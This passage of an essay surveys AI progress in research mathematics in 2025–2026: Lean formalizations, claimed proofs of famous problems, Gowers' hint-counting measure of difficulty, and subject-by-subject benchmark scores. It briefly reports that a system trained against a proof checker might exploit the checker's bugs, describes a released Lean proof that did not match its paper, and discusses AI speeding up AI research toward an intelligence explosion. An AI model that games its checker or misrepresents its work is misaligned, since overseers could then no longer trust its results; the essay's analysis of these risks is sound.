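The run is less informative about the labour of checking statements, because Fermat's theorem is an unusually easy case. Its statement is a single line about powers of whole numbers, and a program confirmed that the line matched the version already in Mathlib. Readers don't need to check the thousands of intermediate statements to trust the result. If one of them doesn't mean what its author intended, but Lean still derives Fermat's theorem from it, the theorem is still proved. (Agents did check one another's statements for truth, which saved them from working on false ones.) A theorem about modular curves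 would be harder to check, because its statement would depend on a long series of definitions, and an error in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

Buzzard told Anthropic that the result was a big step towards formalizing the modern mathematical literature automatically, which would help people find errors in published work and check proofs by AI. But according to The Next Web, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, since the theorem has had an accepted proof since 1995. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, he explained that he had been formalizing a more modern proof than the one Claude used. He also still had work to do, because in a passage that the forum user ajs1998 (2026) quoted, he said he had promised his funder other things too, including additions to Mathlib, Lean's shared code. Most of Claude's proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers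 would accept.

The run is good evidence for Hilton's guess that translation, the second of his two ingredients, was not far beyond the models of 2025. About a year after he made it, a model translated one of the best-known proofs of the twentieth century. The run is weaker evidence that automatic checking can train a system to find new proofs, because the agents had a human proof to follow. Anthropic says that writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove new results. Claude formalizes parts of an argument while it works and uses them to test its ideas, much as it might run a numerical simulation. A checker can therefore help during the search for a proof as well as during training.

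### Proofs too long for people to check

In November 2026, a result tested the premise that checking can go beyond human ability. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, within about a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Hilton's second premise depends on being able to check a proof in this way without understanding it.

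A system trained against a checker might also learn to exploit the checker's bugs. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. The reviewers of Alpöge's proof used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

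These precautions help ensure that a formal proof establishes its formal statement, but not that it matches the paper that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof did not correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to understand the verified proof would have been studying a different argument. This supports Litt's view that somebody still has to compare the formal and informal versions, even when AI has written both.

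A checker also doesn't help mathematicians choose what to prove. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker expects AI to become as creative as any living mathematician, but he considers solving hard problems only a small part of what mathematicians do. Hilton's argument gives a reason to expect rapid progress on problems people have already posed, but much less reason to expect it in theory building.

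### AI that speeds up AI research

In the second route to a Fast world, AI helps to build better AI, a feedback loop that Christiano and Yudkowsky argue about. This route does not need a checker for mathematics. In its extreme form, often called an intelligence explosion, the process eventually continues without people.

AI can speed up research without causing runaway progress, because later improvements may be harder to find. For progress to accelerate, each new generation of AI must increase the speed of research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next generation increases. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast but requires 1.2 times as much work as the one before. The next generation then takes 9.6 months and the one after that takes 7.7. If each generation instead makes research 1.2 times as fast and requires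 1.5 times as much work, the next two take 15 months and nearly 19. AI still helps in this second case, since without it they would take 18 months and 27. A company's report that AI saves its researchers time therefore shows that AI helps, but not that it speeds up research by enough for progress to accelerate.

Partial automation also speeds up a project less than it speeds up the automated part. If engineering takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The reader who disagreed with Hilton about informal checking thought that fully automating research engineering could make AI progress about three times as fast. By the same arithmetic, even instantaneous engineering would triple the speed only if engineering had taken up two thirds of the time. Experiments also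 need computing power, which better engineers can use more efficiently but cannot supply without limit.

AI researchers disagree about how far the process will go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. The interviewers invited 182 people and recruited some because they had published on the subject, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers accept them. They also predate the mathematical results of 2026.

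Those results do not settle the question. After the Riemann announcement, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggested that the ability behind such a proof might resemble the mathematical optimization that makes AI models more capable, or might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. It said nobody knew which was true. Even an impressive proof does not measure either factor in the feedback condition. A better test would compare how long each new generation of AI takes to build as AI does more of the work. It would also have to account for spending on computers, since progress can speed up just because companies buy more of them.

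The two routes could also combine. The same reader argued that AI which was far superhuman at everything easy to check could do many of the coding tasks in AI research, and perhaps some small research tasks too. AI's lead in mathematics might then be short, because its contributions to AI research would improve it at other work. In that case, Hilton's forecast of several years in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at most jobs would be wrong, even if he were right about mathematics.

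People outside the companies might not see this happening. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. One reason they gave was that computing power might be worth more to a company for its own research than for serving customers. Steady progress inside a company could then look like a Jump to everyone else when the company publishes a result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from internal models that, as Baker notes, nobody outside the company could use.

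## Whether research needs abilities that current systems lack

Both routes to a Fast world assume that AI systems can progress from short problems to research by getting better at what they already do. Some mathematicians find this plausible because they see research as a longer chain of the small steps that models already take. On this view, a model that took those steps more reliably, and for longer, would be doing research. Others think research also needs abilities that current systems lack, such as inventing a definition or recognising a question worth asking. If they are right, more computing power could produce many more results like today's and still leave people to do the work that needs those abilities.

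### Research as a longer chain

In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, compares mathematical reasoning to long multiplication. Few people know 437 × 82 by heart, but anyone who has learned the method can break it into steps they do know, such as 2 × 7 = 14. Kontorovich suggests that hard reasoning often consists of many easy steps chained together. Every step has to be right. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a chain of 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 37% of the time. Kontorovich allows that the move from school mathematics to research may only require systems that can sustain much longer chains.

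Each step in such a chain could be a shallow generalization, which applies a known technique to a case only slightly different from earlier uses. Daniel Litt has wondered whether enough of these steps add up to a new idea. In his interview with Epoch AI, before the unit distance result, he described a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one. A new technique may just be a hundred different things put together in some way. That takes time, but Litt did not know whether time is enough. He said he very rarely has a brilliant idea that simply solves a problem. When he wakes in the night with the answer, he has typically been thinking about the problem for months.

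*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) examines how language models build chains of reasoning by asking them to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what was available within his system. The models tended to work up from basic tools instead of citing later, more established results, and they were more likely to depart from Euclid's approach when the proof was complex.

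Mathematicians cite established results partly to shorten their proofs. If a theorem lets a system replace 1,000 steps with 100, a system that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 37% of the time instead of 0.004%. Cutting the number of steps to a tenth helps about as much as cutting the error rate at each step to a tenth. The models' habit doesn't show that they are unable to use higher-level results, but it would greatly reduce their chance of success in research, where arguments are much longer than Euclid's.

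### Counting the hints

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) gave a shortened version of the proof, and each commented on it separately. Timothy Gowers asked in his comments how one could tell whether humans still have an ability that AI lacks.

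Gowers proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints are k bits long, an expert without them could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. His rough measure is therefore 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof from the right hints.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This gives only one bit of information, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers would count it as more because most experts believed the conjecture. He had thought about the problem a little himself and had never thought of trying to disprove it. A second hint would lead an expert to generalize Erdős's square grid construction by treating its points as numbers in a particular number system and then replacing that system with a richer one. The mathematician Will Sawin supplied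 a third hint, which was to use a sequence of larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes involved within a fixed size. He thought an expert would probably still need more help.

It seemed to Gowers that the full list would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem of Erdős's would have needed a much longer list. When he first heard the news, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample.

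The number of trials grows rapidly with the number of hints a proof needs. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Gowers's, that there are 100 plausible hints at each stage and the solver finds out whether it chose well only at the end. A proof that needs three hints then takes up to 100³ = 1,000,000 trials, and each further hint multiplies that number by 100. A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore allows only one more hint. But if a system learns to narrow the candidates to 10 at each stage, three hints take at most 1,000 trials, and a million trials are enough for six.

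If computing power grew tenfold a year, the system would improve gradually, gaining one hint every two years. Going from three hints to six would take six years, so a sudden improvement in judgement with the same effect would be equivalent to six years of this progress. Judgement could also improve gradually, for instance by cutting the candidates from 100 to 90 one year and to 80 the next. Recognising partial success helps even more. A solver that could tell after each stage whether it had chosen well would need at most 300 trials for three hints, because it would never have to try combinations of candidates.

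Gowers returned to the subject in August, after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He guessed that models do best on problems where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one works. He thought humans were still better at digging into a problem until a conceptual argument appears. Experts who examined the AI solutions were often amazed at first, then decided that a suitable specialist could have found them quite easily with a small hint. Models can try a million ideas but may not be much good at narrowing 100 candidates to 10.

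According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers gave two reasons why this kind of judgement may not emerge on its own. First, published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have almost no record of which directions people abandoned, or why, to learn from. Second, a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning what to skip. Reinforcement learning weakens the first reason, because a model can learn from the many dead ends it produces in training. The second reason is weaker for problems that need many hints, because no system is fast enough to try everything.

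The model's working suggests that it already has some judgement. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the remarks, read it and found that the model moved quickly through a vast array of ideas until it reached the crucial one, which it then pursued methodically. It also spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although the general belief was that none existed. Shankar attributed this to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a leaning towards constructions. That leaning would have helped here even without good intuition, so one success isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

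### Work that lasts for months

In a July 2025 passage that Willison quoted, Litt listed possible obstacles to AI research in mathematics, including long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards. He thought many of them also kept AI from doing other jobs. He told Epoch AI that the biggest obstacle was the length of the work, because models could not do any task that takes a person six months. One of his own problems took much longer. He came across it in a 2016 talk and solved it in 2024, with the help of a result that did not exist until 2023.

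Work that takes a person months may take a machine much less time. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) reports that the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. Jacob Tsimerman suggested that AI systems may also have an edge because they can explore difficult territory for longer without being overwhelmed, although he did not think this was robustly true yet. He had briefly looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture and had thought of using number systems of increasing size, but he found the idea scary because such constructions take a lot of time and often fail.

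Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem largely answers the objection about consistency, although the agents were following a human proof that was already known to work. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, points out that researchers may work on a problem on and off for decades without clear feedback on whether they are going in the right direction. He still expects AI to improve, partly because the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, has been growing exponentially.

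### Getting to know a new object

Litt told Epoch AI that mathematicians get to know a new kind of object by playing with it and working out examples and special cases, which gradually gives them intuitions about how it behaves. Peter Scholze, a leading arithmetic geometer, has been developing a theory of "Gestalten", a new kind of space. Litt said that models could find the paper online but could not work with the object. To learn about it properly, they would need further training, which costs far more than asking a person to study it.

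Greg Burnham, who was interviewing Litt, replied that models already play with examples a little in their written working, and that this might scale. Litt said he was not necessarily sceptical. A shared record of proved theorems, like the one in the Fermat project, also partly avoids the need for retraining. But using a stored theorem takes less understanding than knowing what to expect of an unfamiliar object. The famous problems that AI solved in 2026 are little evidence either way about whether models have this ability, because they mostly concern objects that mathematicians have written about for decades. Researchers could test for it with any theory published after a model's training.

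### Finding the right statement

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning company, thinks proving theorems is often the easier part of the job. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he gives the example of what he considers his second-best theorem. The proof took a few pages once the preliminaries were in place, and the exact statement was straightforward to write down. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding a conceptual framework in which it was easy to express.

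AI systems have shown some of this ability. On the unit distance problem, the model chose to look for a counterexample when most people were looking for a proof, although those were the only two options. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the remarks, believes that the experts who studied the solution could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, but nobody had a particular reason to bring them together to look for one. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* describes a system that searches the literature for open problems and attempts them at scale, so it chooses among questions that people have already thought worth asking.

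Training a system to ask new questions is much harder, because there is no obvious way to score the result. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes interestingness as very hard to spot and impossible to define, especially for new ideas. The researchers chose a benchmark with a known answer, in which their system had to formulate two definitions of the Euler characteristic and relate them to each other. (For a solid with flat faces, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. It equals 2 for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and for every other convex solid with flat faces.) A system that passed would have formed a useful concept from examples, but the researchers already knew that the concept was valuable. Someone who asks a new question has to judge its value before anyone knows the answer. According to Noam Brown,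 OpenAI's Astra was still not doing this in August.

### Theory building

In a passage that Bessis quotes, Scholze says it took him several months, or perhaps a year, to find a name for "diamonds", a kind of geometric object, and another two or three years to find the right definition. He says the definitions, not the proofs, were by far the hardest part of the paper.

The record up to August 2026 contains little of this kind of work. The essay on Schneier on Security sorts the AI results into counterexamples and known techniques applied where experts had not thought to use them. Litt saw a related weakness in AI solutions to the first set of First Proof problems. He said, in comments that Bessis also quotes, that human authors often develop useful new objects and terminology while writing a solution, whereas the models usually "just plow ahead". The models' proofs of Euclid's propositions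 are similar.

There are good reasons to doubt that theory building is a separate ability. Litt told Epoch AI that it depends on ordinary work, in which many people go through examples and notice patterns before somebody packages the patterns into a new object. Scholze says nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and one has to find problems where progress requires a new concept. A system that attempts thousands of problems would come across many such problems. Even a highly creative idea can turn out to be a recombination of existing ones. Bessis considers one of his definitions his most creative idea, but it turned out to be essentially equivalent to a construction from a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance early on. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories as well as solving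 problems.

The most interesting case is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November, which ran to 17 million lines. Earlier in the year, Bessis had asked mathematicians to think about how they would respond if an AI company produced a proof in two million lines of Lean, though he did not expect this exact scenario. Litt had told Epoch AI that a proof would presumably require objects and theories that did not yet exist. If he was right, the proof contains new theory, but one would need to know whether Alpöge or Claude contributed the new concepts. If known ideas were enough, even the most famous problems are a poor test of theory building. Bessis similarly argues that solving a big conjecture used to be reliable evidence that somebody had found a new concept.

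*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which systems start with only the knowledge available before a certain date and develop their own mathematics. If they reinvented group theory, that would be strong evidence of theory building. But they might develop a mathematics without recognisable versions of arithmetic or functions, and people would struggle to judge its quality. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) expect AI to explore a world of formal proofs, only small parts of which suit human understanding. An AI system could be building theories in the rest of that world that mathematicians would not recognise as theories.

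### Knowing when a proof is wrong

Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the one with a mistake. He would much rather have 10 papers a year that came with formal proofs. Human papers contain mistakes too, but readers can judge a paper by signs such as how its author handles awkward cases. They lose those signs when every paper comes from the same source. Bessis adds that mistakes in human papers tend to be fixable, because the authors understand what they are doing and are almost always right about the general direction.

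Kontorovich goes too far when he claims that better accuracy cannot solve the problem, even at 99.999%. If a theorem depends on 100 papers, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. If each paper has a 99.999% chance, that rises to 99.9%, which is probably higher than most mathematicians could claim for the papers they cite.

Systems were far below that level in early 2026. Litt wrote after the first First Proof test that even the best ones could not reliably detect when they were producing nonsense, and OpenAI itself did not know which of its solutions were correct. He also told Epoch AI that he had counted 12 or 13 papers posted online over two months about the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. All but one were nonsense, and he thought language models had clearly written them. He used to dismiss such papers in ten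 seconds, but the newer ones took him a few minutes. Wood warned in May that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

Of the abilities that models supposedly lack, noticing their own mistakes is the one developers have done most to make up for. Claude can now use Lean to check its work, both while searching for a proof and once it has one. Because Lean does the checking, the model may be no better at noticing its own mistakes in ordinary prose. This matters less as formalization gets easier, but it still matters for arguments that nobody has formalized and for deciding whether a half-finished idea is worth pursuing.

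### Problems that lack attention

An attention-limited problem is one that remains open mainly because few capable people have worked on it. Litt's example is the open question of whether M23, a particular finite group, is the symmetry group of the solutions to some polynomial equation with rational coefficients. He thinks the problem is probably hard, but that the United States could get it solved by spending a substantial part of its $200 million annual mathematics budget on it. Many other problems may not be hard at all. Mathematicians specialise so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand the terms in a given problem, and none of them may have had time to think about it.

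A famous problem can also lack the right kind of attention. Noga Alon, one of the nine, wrote that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, listed four conditions that one good mathematician had to meet: spending serious time on the problem, trying hard to disprove the conjecture, believing in the approach through other number systems, and knowing enough advanced number theory to complete it. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent (these numbers are again invented), only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Sawin explained that even that person might have given up, because the most natural generalization of Erdős's construction gives the same bound in every number system, so there is no sign that the right choice would help.

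Litt also cited the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture as well-known problems that were each solved by a short, clever argument. He thought such cases had been rare but suspected that AI would soon find quite a few more. Bessis expects a gigantic number. He uses "the Overhang" to mean the supply of unnoticed results that someone could get by connecting ideas already in the literature. A professional mathematician has typically read a few hundred papers out of millions, while a model can train on nearly all of them. The supply is also replenished, because people who solve problems tend to introduce new concepts and questions.

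Observers disagree about how much of the AI record consists of such easy problems. Gowers recalled that mathematicians could laugh off many of the early Erdős solutions because the model had only found an answer in the literature. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that systems were still mostly reusing techniques they had learned. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* describes an Erdős problem that an amateur solved that spring with a GPT-5.4 Pro subscription. The problem may have been easier than people had assumed, but researchers had still missed the trick.

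People usually call a problem easy after seeing the answer. Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to declare a completed proof obvious, and Litt told Epoch AI that judging difficulty this way leads to moving the goalposts. Bloom, however, judged the unit distance problem before it was solved. In April, he included it in a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. OpenAI's model solved it about a month later.

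The number of attention-limited problems determines how many results AI could produce without any deeper ability. Suppose that 20,000 open problems could each be solved by the right expert in a few days, and that a new system can solve a tenth of them. It would produce 2,000 results as fast as the company could run it, and many specialists would see a question from their own field settled that year. If there were only 200 such problems, it would produce 20. In the first case, people might think they were living in a Fast world, even though the system could solve nothing that needed a new theory. Progress could then slow sharply once the system had worked through the list.

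A count of solved problems is therefore weak evidence about the missing abilities. A solution is stronger evidence if experts with the right knowledge had already worked hard in the right direction and failed. Litt's subject, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, may provide many such cases. He considers all its problems neglected in a sense, because so few people work on it, but he thinks its well-known open problems usually need new theory rather than a clever argument. In May 2026 he said that AI had so far had minimal effect on the subject, but he did not expect that to last long.

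## Why ability differs between subfields

In the spring of 2026, AI was solving open problems in combinatorics but had done little in algebraic geometry. An outsider would struggle to say which subject is harder, so the gap needs an explanation, and the forecast depends on what it is. If some subfields are hard for AI because of the way it learns, specialists in them could stay ahead for many years after AI has overtaken other mathematicians. If the gap comes from how companies trained a few particular models, or from which problems people chose to try, the next model or the next list of problems could close it.

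### Uneven compared with what?

AI's abilities are called jagged because the tasks it does well and the tasks it does badly can look equally hard to people. For example, Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* reports that the best models in 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment that the management scholar Ethan Mollick and his colleagues ran with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better than those who didn't on a range of ordinary tasks, but they were less likely to reach the right answer on one task that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's ability.

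Mathematicians are also uneven across subfields, which complicates the comparison between AI and people. A graph theorist may find a problem about networks routine and one about polynomial equations impossible, while an algebraic geometer may find the reverse. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that he didn't know of any mathematician who could prove the same theorems he does. He also suggested that algebraic geometry may be considered difficult because people are rather bad at it, since they have to learn many definitions and hold a huge theory in their heads. Learning the definitions and keeping track of the theory may not be hard for AI.

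Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 79 of the new problems in *Soohak* to five teams of five people to find a human standard to compare models with. A team of researchers with PhDs scored lower than two teams of undergraduates with olympiad experience. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, since having 4.5 hours for problems from many subjects suits people trained for contests. A model that scored between those teams would be above or below "human level" depending on which team was used as the standard.

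For forecasts, the relevant comparison is between AI and the specialists in each subfield. By that measure, AI's ability is uneven if it is far better than combinatorialists at combinatorics and far worse than algebraic geometers at algebraic geometry. Testing this would require a separate panel of specialists for every subfield, so it is easier to report the share of problems that a model solves in each one. That share depends on the difficulty of the chosen problems as well as the model's ability.

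### Litt's account and the scores

In January 2026, Litt described what he said was only an impression of the models' strengths and weaknesses. He thought they were definitely better than he was at proving inequalities, at least of the kind where it helps to write code. They were also comparatively strong in optimization, the study of how to find the best value of some quantity, and made a real attempt at problems in combinatorics. In algebraic geometry and number theory, he found them "just not that good". Asked to prove a statement in algebraic geometry, a model mostly searched the literature for the statement or something very close to it, then perhaps added one or two steps of reasoning. Litt thought that the models knew more than any person in some subjects, but that a graduate student with the same knowledge could have done much more with it.

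Son and colleagues tested models of roughly the same generation, and their scores by subject look quite different:

| Subject | Problems | Average score of 18 models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series and summability | 36 | 69.8% | 80.6% |
| Real functions | 115 | 59.4% | 75.1% |
| Number theory | 269 | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Geometry | 95 | 48.0% | 65.3% |
| Probability | 24 | 45.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear algebra | 33 | 38.7% | 55.6% |
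| Combinatorics | 131 | 31.2% | 51.9% |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 30 | 24.7% | 57.8% |
| Rings and algebras | 24 | 14.6% | 48.6% |

Number theory is near the top and combinatorics near the bottom. The order is similar on olympiad problems. In *MathNet* (2026), GPT-5 scored 79.4% in algebra, 73.0% in number theory, 64.1% in discrete mathematics (which includes combinatorics) and 56.3% in geometry. Discrete mathematics had the lowest solve rate in *MathDuels* (2026), in which models write problems for one another.

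These scores don't refute Litt, because the benchmark subjects differ in content from the research fields they are named after. Many of the number theory problems in *Soohak* are contest-style exercises in modular arithmetic and factorization, which have little in common with the number theory that Litt works on. He was also describing how models approach problems, not how often they succeed. A model can make a real attempt at a combinatorics problem and fail, then get full marks on an algebraic geometry problem by finding the right formula in a paper. *MathDuels* does not treat its result as a ranking of fields, partly because problems in technical subjects such as topology are harder to write correctly.

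### Algebraic geometry by November

A better test of Litt's account came out in November 2026. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, took 341 theorems from 24 textbooks, lecture courses and other advanced sources. Human experts wrote each statement in Lean, and nine models had to supply the formal proofs in a fixed-budget run, with a limit of $200 per theorem. These are some of the results:

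| Source | Tasks | Solved by GPT-6 Astra | Solved by the best other model | Solved by the weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| The Stacks Project | 32 | 31 | 28 | 20 |
| Tensor categories | 13 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Arithmetic geometry | 26 | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Algebraic geometry | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Number theory | 24 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Graph theory and additive combinatorics | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
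| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

Eight of the nine models solved at most one of the eight tasks from the algebraic geometry course, while the ninth, Astra, solved six. Astra's success rate was about the same in combinatorics, though eight or nine tasks are too few to tell which subfield it handles better. The Stacks Project, a reference work, also covers algebraic geometry, but even the weakest model solved 20 of its 32 tasks. Knowing the subfield is therefore a poor way to predict how well a model will do on a particular set of theorems from it.

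These results make part of Litt's January account outdated. A model that could only find a statement in the literature and add a step or two could not have written these proofs, which often ran to hundreds of lines and had to pass Lean's checks at every step. Number theory no longer looks like a weak subject either, since the Riemann Hypothesis belongs to it. But the theorems in the test already had published proofs, which the models could read. The test shows that Astra can handle the objects of algebraic geometry, but gives much less evidence about whether it can discover anything in the field.

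### Training data

Litt guessed that the models were strong in inequalities because there is more data on inequalities than on algebraic geometry, and it is easier to generate. A short program can produce true inequalities without limit. For example, squares are never negative, so (a − b)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to a² + b² ≥ 2ab, and substituting other expressions for a and b gives new inequalities. It is harder to see how a short program would produce interesting true statements about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Litt also believed that OpenAI employed optimization experts who had generated data and guided the models in that subject.

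Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for its effects. *MathAdv* (2026) compares several systems that write formal proofs. Two families of specialised provers, whose developers had emphasised formal and competition-style mathematics, did best in number theory and linear algebra. OpenAI's Codex, which ran the general-purpose GPT-5.4, scored highest of any system in combinatorics and functional analysis. Systems with different training had different strengths on the same problems, as one would expect if training matters. But every system scored 0% on topology, so differences in training can't be the whole explanation.

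In *Soohak*, too, the leading model changed from subject to subject. Gemini 3 Pro led in number theory and combinatorics, Grok 4.1 Fast in geometry and probability, and an open-weight OpenAI model in linear algebra. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 33 problems in linear algebra, luck alone could easily move a model's score by eight or nine points, and with 18 models in the comparison, an unexpected one is likely to lead in at least one subject. In the November test, Astra was much stronger than the other models and came first or tied for first on all 24 sources.

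Companies' choices seem to shape ability on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, most generations of Anthropic's Claude have been better at software engineering than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics was small by spring 2026. If a weakness comes from what a company chose to train on, the company can often remove it by training on different data, provided that suitable data exist or can be made.

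### Code and formal libraries

In some subfields, a model can also test its ideas by running a program. If someone conjectured that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, a few lines of code would find the counterexample n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41². Litt's contrasting example is a conjecture about the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold, an object attached to a certain three-dimensional shape. He thought that probably no one could write code that would help find a counterexample.

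*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of research-level questions written by mathematicians, reports that a model may perform very differently with and without the ability to run code. Algebraic geometry was the largest subject in the collection, with 36 questions, but the general finding does not show which subjects gain most. Arnal and colleagues measured the effect of tools more cleanly for formal proofs. On 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and only four when it could not run Lean. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38 with all its tools and only one without Lean.

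Lean can check a proof in algebraic geometry as readily as a proof of an inequality, so formal tools could give every subfield some of the feedback that only a few get from ordinary programs. But an error message from Lean shows only that a particular attempt at a proof does not work, whereas a program that finds n = 40 shows that the conjecture is false.

Lean is most useful where its library, Mathlib, already contains the relevant definitions and results, and *MathAdv* suggests that gaps in the library may explain some of the differences it found between domains. Arnal and colleagues deliberately chose theorems that Mathlib did not directly cover. In Astra's accepted proofs, 94% of the code that the result depended on was supporting material, and only 6% was the proof of the target theorem itself. Nearly three quarters of the solutions introduced new definitions. The longer Astra's solution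 to a task was, the fewer of the nine models had solved that task (correlation −0.84). When Arnal and colleagues compared results by source, however, they saw little evidence that models specialised by field.

Gaps in the library could explain why the models did so much better on the Stacks Project than on the algebraic geometry course, if the theorems from the Stacks Project needed less new material. They could also explain why every system in the August comparison scored zero in topology. Three months later, Astra solved 10 of 16 tasks in algebraic topology, and each of the other models solved at least two. The tasks were different, so these results don't measure progress, but they do show that current models can do some topology in Lean. Library coverage cannot explain unevenness in ordinary written proofs, because an author who writes in prose can simply cite an earlier result.

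Greg Burnham offered Litt another explanation, that models are weak at visual and spatial reasoning and so may do best on problems that can be solved by manipulating symbols. Models' low scores in school geometry are consistent with this. Litt was sceptical because mathematicians think in very different ways, and some well-known geometers cannot form mental images.

### Recall and reasoning

One of Litt's explanations is that the same question can test different abilities in a person and in a model. A person working on a problem may realise, after some work, that an intermediate result would be enough to solve it. They then have to guess that the result is true, and either prove it or find it in the literature. All of this takes reasoning. A model trained on most of the literature may already have the result, so it can skip the hardest part. Litt concluded that benchmarks mainly measure a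 model's knowledge, even when the same problems would measure a person's reasoning.

Epoch AI has data that bear on this. When it built Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, it asked the people who wrote the problems to rate them from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity they required. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, published in October 2025, most models did worse on problems that required more background or more precision. Scores also fell as the creativity rating rose, but this correlation was much weaker. (Burnham told Litt that there was no correlation with creativity at all, which is a slightly stronger claim than the written report makes.)

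This is roughly what Litt's explanation predicts. People call a problem creative when the solver has to think of an unexpected step. If that step is already in print, a model may not need to think of it, and Epoch AI notes that the techniques needed for FrontierMath problems often are in print, even when the people who wrote them don't realise it. The ratings are rough, since one author's 4 for creativity might be another's 2, and this makes any correlation look weaker. But the background ratings were presumably just as rough and still correlated with the scores. Litt raised a more serious difficulty. People who write benchmark problems are busy and tend to choose something they already know how to solve, so the benchmark may contain few problems that are creative in the sense that matters for research.

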